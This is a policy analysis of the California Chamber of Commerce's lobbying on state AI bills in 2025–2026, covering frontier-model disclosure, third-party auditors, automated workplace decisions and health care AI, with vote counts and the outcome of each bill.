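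The Chamber was more conciliatory than some other industry groups, such as Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group, which opposed the bill outright. Chamber of Progress argued that risks such as a model evading human control were too abstract to regulate. It also criticised a $100 million threshold for computing costs, which was not in the version then before the committee.

Anthropic supported SB 53. It told the committee that it would prefer federal rules, but that AI advances "won't wait for consensus in Washington". It liked the bill's reliance on disclosure, which it contrasted with the "prescriptive technical mandates" of SB 1047. It also had a competitive reason to support the bill, since it already published a safety framework and detailed reports on its models. It warned that without a law, developers might cut back on such work to compete.

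No other frontier developer spoke at the hearing. Diane Dixon, the committee's vice chair, asked Wiener why the large platforms had taken no position, and he said he could not speak for them. Google and Meta stayed silent themselves, but both support or belong to all three associations that asked for changes in the letter.

The committee passed SB 53 on a 12–1 vote, and the full Assembly passed it 45–7 the next day. Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The Chamber does not seem to have treated the bill as a major defeat. In its end-of-session report on priority bills, CalChamber (2025) listed 18 bills under privacy and cybersecurity, but not SB 53.

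SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Before it passed, the Department of Justice expected to spend about $2 million a year on it. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, which the final version assigned to the Office of Emergency Services. The state's first public summaries of safety incidents and whistleblower reports are due by January 1, 2027, as are the Department of Technology's first recommendations on whom the law should cover. The summaries will be anonymous and combine information from different companies, so they may show how often incidents occur but not which developer was responsible.

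### The audit laws of 2026

Two other bills dealt with outside audits. AB 1405, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, creates a state register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a class of approved auditors called independent verification organisations, which assess the risks of AI systems and models.

The Chamber opposed AB 1405 in 2025 as premature, preferring that companies assess themselves or hire outside assessors voluntarily. This put it at odds with the working group, whose report it had often quoted on SB 53. The report calls third-party risk assessment "essential" because developers alone cannot fully understand the risks of their models. AB 1405 stalled that August on the Senate's suspense file. The state agency that would run the register had estimated the cost at $5 million to $10 million a year, according to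 the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

The Chamber opposed SB 813 unless it was amended. The 2025 version, which also stalled, would have had private organisations certify AI models as safe, and the Chamber said the process lacked clear and objective criteria. McNerney's 2026 version proposed a seven-member state commission to write the standards for audits. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026) quotes the Chamber's objection that seven people could not have enough expertise to set standards for fields as different as health care, finance and cybersecurity. The Chamber also objected that the bill did not say whether the commission had to follow the state's Administrative Procedure Act, which requires agencies to give notice of new rules and take public comment. It warned that if the commission skipped this process, the standards might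 become binding in practice without the usual safeguards.

The committee's staff responded to these practical objections by suggesting that expert working groups draft the standards and that the commission adopt them through the normal rule-making process. McNerney also agreed to have the commission align its standards with existing ones where practicable. TechNet objected more broadly that a California standard would add to a "growing patchwork" of state rules.

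The final law gives the work to the Government Operations Agency, according to the law firm Wiley's summary of the session, *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments*. The commission that the Chamber had criticised therefore appears to have been dropped. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group for software companies, continued to oppose the bill in an August letter, objecting to a verification system specific to one state. The Assembly passed SB 813 by 67 votes to 6 on August 30, 2026, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813*.

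Newsom signed both bills on September 9. In a status report as of early July, CalChamber (2026) still listed SB 813 as "Oppose Unless Amended" and did not include AB 1405 among its privacy bills. SB 813 changed again after that, so the report does not show whether the Chamber opposed the version that became law.

The two bills create a supply of qualified auditors, but supporters described them in July as a voluntary framework, which suggests that no developer has to hire one. Illinois has gone further. *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that the state's governor signed a law in July 2026 requiring major frontier developers to have an independent audit every year. Anthropic's position has also changed. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for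 the government to be able to block the release of any that failed.

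## Bills on automated decisions, workplaces and health care

Unlike SB 1047 and SB 53, many of the other AI bills the Chamber has fought also regulate businesses that use AI but don't develop it, such as a grocer that ranks job applicants with software or a hospital that directs patients' calls with AI. These bills affect far more of the Chamber's members.

Fourteen associations signed CalChamber's letter asking Newsom to veto SB 1047. A year later, 56 other organisations signed its *SB 7 (McNerney) Employment* (2025), a request to veto a bill on automated decisions at work. Thirty of them were local chambers of commerce, and the rest included credit unions, winegrape growers and car washes. Public bodies are also employers, and cities, counties and school administrators opposed the next version of the bill.

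### The case against AB 1018

Bauer-Kahan's AB 1018 covered "consequential decisions" about jobs, housing, credit, health care, education and other essentials. Developers of decision software would have had to test it for accuracy and bias and, from 2030, hire outside auditors to check that they had. Businesses using the software would have had to notify people before and after a decision, and let them correct their data and appeal. The Chamber objected to nearly all of this in *AB 1018 (Bauer-Kahan) Automated Decision Systems* (2025), a coalition letter sent that August.

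The Chamber's main complaint was that the bill covered software that merely "assists" a human decision. It warned that this might include an appointment calendar or a phone system that routes callers to the right clinic. An ordinary calendar is a poor example because, as a footnote in the letter explains, the software had to derive from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI, and to produce something like a score or recommendation that materially affects people. Some call-routing systems might meet that definition.

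The Chamber wanted the bill limited to systems that make the final decision with no human involved. That would have exempted systems whose recommendations a manager approves without reading. Unions cite a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a CV-writing site, in which 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers. A fifth of those said they let it decide without human input. If these rough figures are right, the Chamber's version would have covered about one manager in eight and left out most of those who use AI for these decisions.

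It also asked for an exemption for businesses with 100 or fewer employees, which would have covered most of its own members.

The Chamber had a better case on notices. A staffing agency might search thousands of CVs, some belonging to people who never applied for the job, and it cannot notify those people before using the software that finds them. Afterwards it might have had to send each rejected person an individual explanation and handle their appeals. Bauer-Kahan had agreed in the Senate Judiciary Committee to replace the advance notice with a general one, but the amended bill only let businesses send it by automatic reply. Parts of the Chamber's letter were out of date, as with SB 1047. The Chamber acknowledged that the right to opt out of automated decisions was gone, but argued against it later in the letter.

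The bill allowed penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, even if nobody was harmed. The Chamber complained that the bill did not define what counted as one violation. If one faulty assessment affected 1,000 people, the maximum might be $25,000 or $25 million. California's privacy law sets a maximum of $2,500 per violation, or $7,500 if the violation is intentional. The Chamber asked for at least 60 days to fix a problem before any penalty.

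It also argued that discrimination by software is already illegal, that people may be more biased than programs, and that a program's bias is easier to find. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis, *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026), gives some contrary evidence. Amazon abandoned an automated hiring system in 2015 after realising that it excluded women, because the company had trained it on ten years of CVs, mostly from men. The journalist Hilke Schellmann got consistently high scores from another hiring tool by reading it an irrelevant Wikipedia entry in German.

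The Amazon case partly supports the Chamber, since the bias came from past hiring and the company could detect it. But Amazon had to look for the bias to find it, and AB 1018 would have required every developer to do the same. Rejected applicants also have difficulty using existing discrimination law if they don't know that software assessed them.

### What the bills would have cost

The Chamber said AB 1018 would raise prices but gave no estimate. It said that giving workers access to their data under SB 7 would probably take "dozens of hours" of staff or legal time. It did not say whether this was per request or per year, or where the figure came from.

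The larger estimates came from legislative staff and concerned public spending. According to LAist's *Three bills would protect California workers from AI management*, enforcing SB 7 against private companies would have cost the state $600,000 or more, and AB 1018 could have cost state agencies, local agencies and the courts hundreds of millions of dollars. The AB 1018 estimate surprised Bauer-Kahan, because earlier reporting suggested that the state made little use of automated decision systems. Nearly 200 state agencies had reported using no high-risk systems, but LAist also found that agencies were using them or had used them, so nobody had a reliable count. Senate staff had a similar problem with SB 947, the successor to SB 7. They estimated that a day in court costs about $10,500, but California Legislature's *SB 947 (McNerney)* describes the number of new cases as unknown.

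These estimates matter even when they are rough, because costly bills go to the suspense file. In August 2025, while SB 7 was on that file, McNerney responded to questions about its cost by promising to remove workers' right to appeal, a right the Chamber had been opposing.

Supporters replied that doing nothing has costs too. The legal scholar Veena Dubal argued that algorithms already influence pay and that taxpayers bear some of the cost of low wages, but the article gives no figure for that cost either.

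### From SB 7 to the "No Robo Bosses Act"

The August 2025 version of SB 7 required employers to give workers 30 days' notice before using AI in decisions about pay, hiring, promotion or firing. It also limited how employers could use customer ratings. The version the Legislature passed did not include the right to appeal, and the Chamber asked Newsom to veto it.

In its letter, CalChamber argued that workers would receive so many notices about scheduling and security software that they would stop reading them. It objected to covering independent contractors, giving the example of a small company whose software caught an IT contractor interfering with customer accounts. The company would have to investigate, notify the contractor and hand over data before ending the contract. CalChamber also objected to giving workers a copy of the data, which might reveal confidential information. It suggested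 limiting notices to high-risk decisions, such as firing or discipline, made with little or no human involvement.

Newsom vetoed SB 7 on October 13, 2025. He agreed that employers' unregulated use of these systems can harm workers, but criticised "unfocused notification requirements on any business using even the most innocuous tools". He also thought customer ratings could help employers reward good work. CalChamber welcomed the veto and said business leaders were ready to work on a "thoughtful, targeted approach".

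The unions then mounted a larger campaign. On February 2, 2026, McNerney introduced SB 947, and another senator introduced a bill on layoffs caused by automation. Fisher Phillips' *California Bills Would Require Human Review of AI Firings* (2026) describes the two bills as a coordinated effort by the state's labor federation. That month, national and state union leaders told Newsom that his record on AI bills would affect their support if he ran for president.

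SB 947 did not require advance notice or notice to job applicants, and it set no limit on customer ratings. Committee staff called it significantly narrower than SB 7. The Chamber's coalition called it "a step backwards" that undid many of the amendments to SB 7. The coalition had some basis for this, because the staff's comparison lists new duties. A worker who asked for data would also have received details such as the software vendor's name and any completed impact assessment. An early version let workers sue their employers, but McNerney removed that provision in June.

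The most important changes came on August 21, ten days before the session ended. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), which tracks the bill version by version, shows several concessions to employers:

- The bill now protected "employees" rather than "workers", which left out independent contractors. It also no longer covered "deactivation", or shutting a worker out of an app. Uber and Lyft had both opposed the bill.
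- Employees could ask for a description of their data, but not for a copy of the last 12 months of it.
- The Labor Commissioner could enforce the law but no longer had to.
- The rules would begin on July 1, 2027.

The final text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) also lacks the June version's general ban on predicting workers' behaviour for use in employment decisions.

Suppose a warehouse uses software to score its employees' speed, and a manager wants to fire the slowest. Under the law, the employer cannot rely on the score alone. If the score is the main reason, a person must corroborate the decision, and the employer cannot use the score if that person finds it inaccurate or cannot confirm it. When it fires the employee, the employer must also give them a separate written notice stating that the decision relied primarily on software, that a person reviewed it, and whom to contact for more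 information. The employee can then ask for a description of the data.

The bill's requirement for human review is weaker than it was in June, when it called for an independent investigation. The reviewer may now use personnel files, interviews or the data that produced the score. If a faulty scanner undercounted an employee's work, a reviewer who looked only at the scanner's records might confirm the mistake.

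The law gives the employee no right to appeal or sue. Only the Labor Commissioner or a public prosecutor can bring a case, and they can seek punitive damages in addition to the civil penalty of $500 per violation.

CalChamber's *2026 Cost Drivers* (2026) says the Chamber removed its label because the August amendments limited SB 947 to discipline and firing. The amendments mostly did so, but three bans still apply to any use of the software: employers may not use it to break labor or civil rights laws, to infer protected characteristics such as religion, or to punish workers for exercising their rights.

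The Chamber remained opposed because of what it called "overly broad definitions or undefined standards", as quoted in WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026). The objection had some merit, because the law still covers software that only assists a decision and doesn't define "primarily" relying on software. In some cases the employer has to prove that it did not rely primarily on software. The clause requiring this proof still mentions "deactivation", which looks like an oversight. Stricter local ordinances and the state privacy agency's own rules also remain in force, although the Chamber had asked for protection from both in AB 1018.

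Still, the law contains most of what the Chamber asked for in its 2025 veto request. It requires notices only for discipline and firing, does not cover contractors, and does not require employers to provide copies of data. The Assembly passed it 53–14, and the Senate agreed to the amendments 28–10. Newsom signed it on September 30, 2026.

### The other bills of 2026

The Chamber's own list gives these results for the main bills on automated decisions, workplaces and health care:

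| Bill | Subject | Outcome | Chamber's final position |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 947 | Automated firing and discipline | Newsom signed it after narrowing | Opposed, label removed |
| SB 951 | Layoffs caused by technology | Newsom signed it after narrowing | Opposed, label removed |
| AB 1331 | Workplace surveillance | Newsom signed it after narrowing | Opposed, label removed |
| AB 1979 | AI in patient care | Newsom signed it after amendments | Neutral, label removed |
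| AB 2575 | Disclosure and liability for AI in health care | Newsom vetoed it | Cost Driver |
| AB 1898 | Notices about workplace technology | Assembly Appropriations held it in May | Cost Driver |
| AB 2027 | Limits on workplace technology | Assembly Appropriations held it in May | Cost Driver |
| SB 1011 | Automated decisions by utilities | Stalled on the Senate floor in May | Cost Driver |
| AB 1018 | Impact assessments | Stalled on the Senate floor in August | Cost Driver |

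AB 1331 narrowed the most. The Chamber had said it would in effect ban surveillance technology at work, including security cameras and anti-theft devices. The August 21 amendments limited the bill to bathrooms. The Chamber removed the label but still opposed this version, and gave no reason in its list.

SB 951 originally required employers to give 90 days' notice of layoffs driven by automation. The Chamber objected that the bill covered effects on hiring and let uninvolved third parties file claims. The final law requires employers to disclose whether AI caused a mass layoff, according to the Governor of California's *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The state's employment department will also study how AI affects hiring. Staff had argued in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 951 (Reyes)* (2026) that policymakers lacked reliable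 data on AI and layoffs, and the narrowed law may still provide some.

The Chamber initially opposed AB 1979, a health care bill, arguing that it imposed burdensome oversight on hospitals and unworkable liability. It became neutral after amendments on July 2 replaced those provisions. It opposed another health care bill, AB 2575, to the end, objecting that the bill placed complete liability on health care organisations and developers for harm to a patient when AI tools were involved. Supporters stressed another part of AB 2575, which would have protected health workers from retaliation if they refused to follow an AI recommendation.

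### Counting wins

Johnson (2026) reported in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded* that Newsom signed seven of the nine AI bills unions had asked him to sign. Lost Coast Outpost published an earlier version of the story, *On AI, Newsom Gives Labor Only Some of What It Demanded* (2026), while Newsom was still deciding on some bills.

The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) had reason to declare victory, because SB 947 requires a person to check an automated firing and no law had required this a year earlier. The Chamber could also see the law as a success, since it burdens employers much less than SB 7 would have. Even the federation's president, Lorena Gonzalez, said that SB 947 "should be a stronger bill". Both sides also gained from AB 1979, which the unions got signed with the amendments the Chamber wanted.

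The unions' total also somewhat overstates their success, because it covers only the nine bills that reached Newsom's desk and omits any union bill that died earlier in the Legislature.

The Chamber's totals have more serious problems. The Chamber said that only one of 29 Cost Drivers in 2025 had passed the Legislature with its "most problematic provisions intact". CalChamber's *Legislative Year Ends with Strong Finish for Business* reports that this bill was SB 7 and that Newsom then vetoed it. But the Chamber chooses the bills and decides which provisions are the most problematic, and CalChamber (2025) says it revised the list through the spring and summer. Some of the bills that had not passed were only delayed, including AB 1331, which became law the next year.

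The 2026 list shows how much the label affects the Chamber's count of losses. Newsom signed seven of the list's 30 bills, which covered all subjects. The Chamber had already removed the label from five of the seven, though it still opposed four of those five. A sixth, SB 259, began as a limit on using personal data to set prices but was about mail ballots by the time Newsom signed it. Only AB 2646, on farm wages, became law with the label still attached. The Chamber could therefore report one loss, although Newsom signed five bills on the list that it opposed.

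Even an accurate count would not show what caused each result. About a third of bills on the suspense file never reach a final vote, whether or not the Chamber has listed them. Newsom's veto of SB 7 gave McNerney his own reason to write a narrower bill, and the unions' influence over a presidential campaign may have given Newsom a reason to sign it.

The failure of AB 1018 may be the Chamber's most valuable success, since the bill would have regulated far more decisions than SB 947 does. The Chamber had also fought earlier versions in 2023 and 2024. Bauer-Kahan brought the bill back in August 2026 and amended it on August 28, but the session ended without a final vote. In 2025, nearly 80 businesses and groups had opposed it, including large health care providers such as Kaiser Permanente, and legislative staff had warned of its cost to the state. Any of these objections might have been enough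 to stop it.
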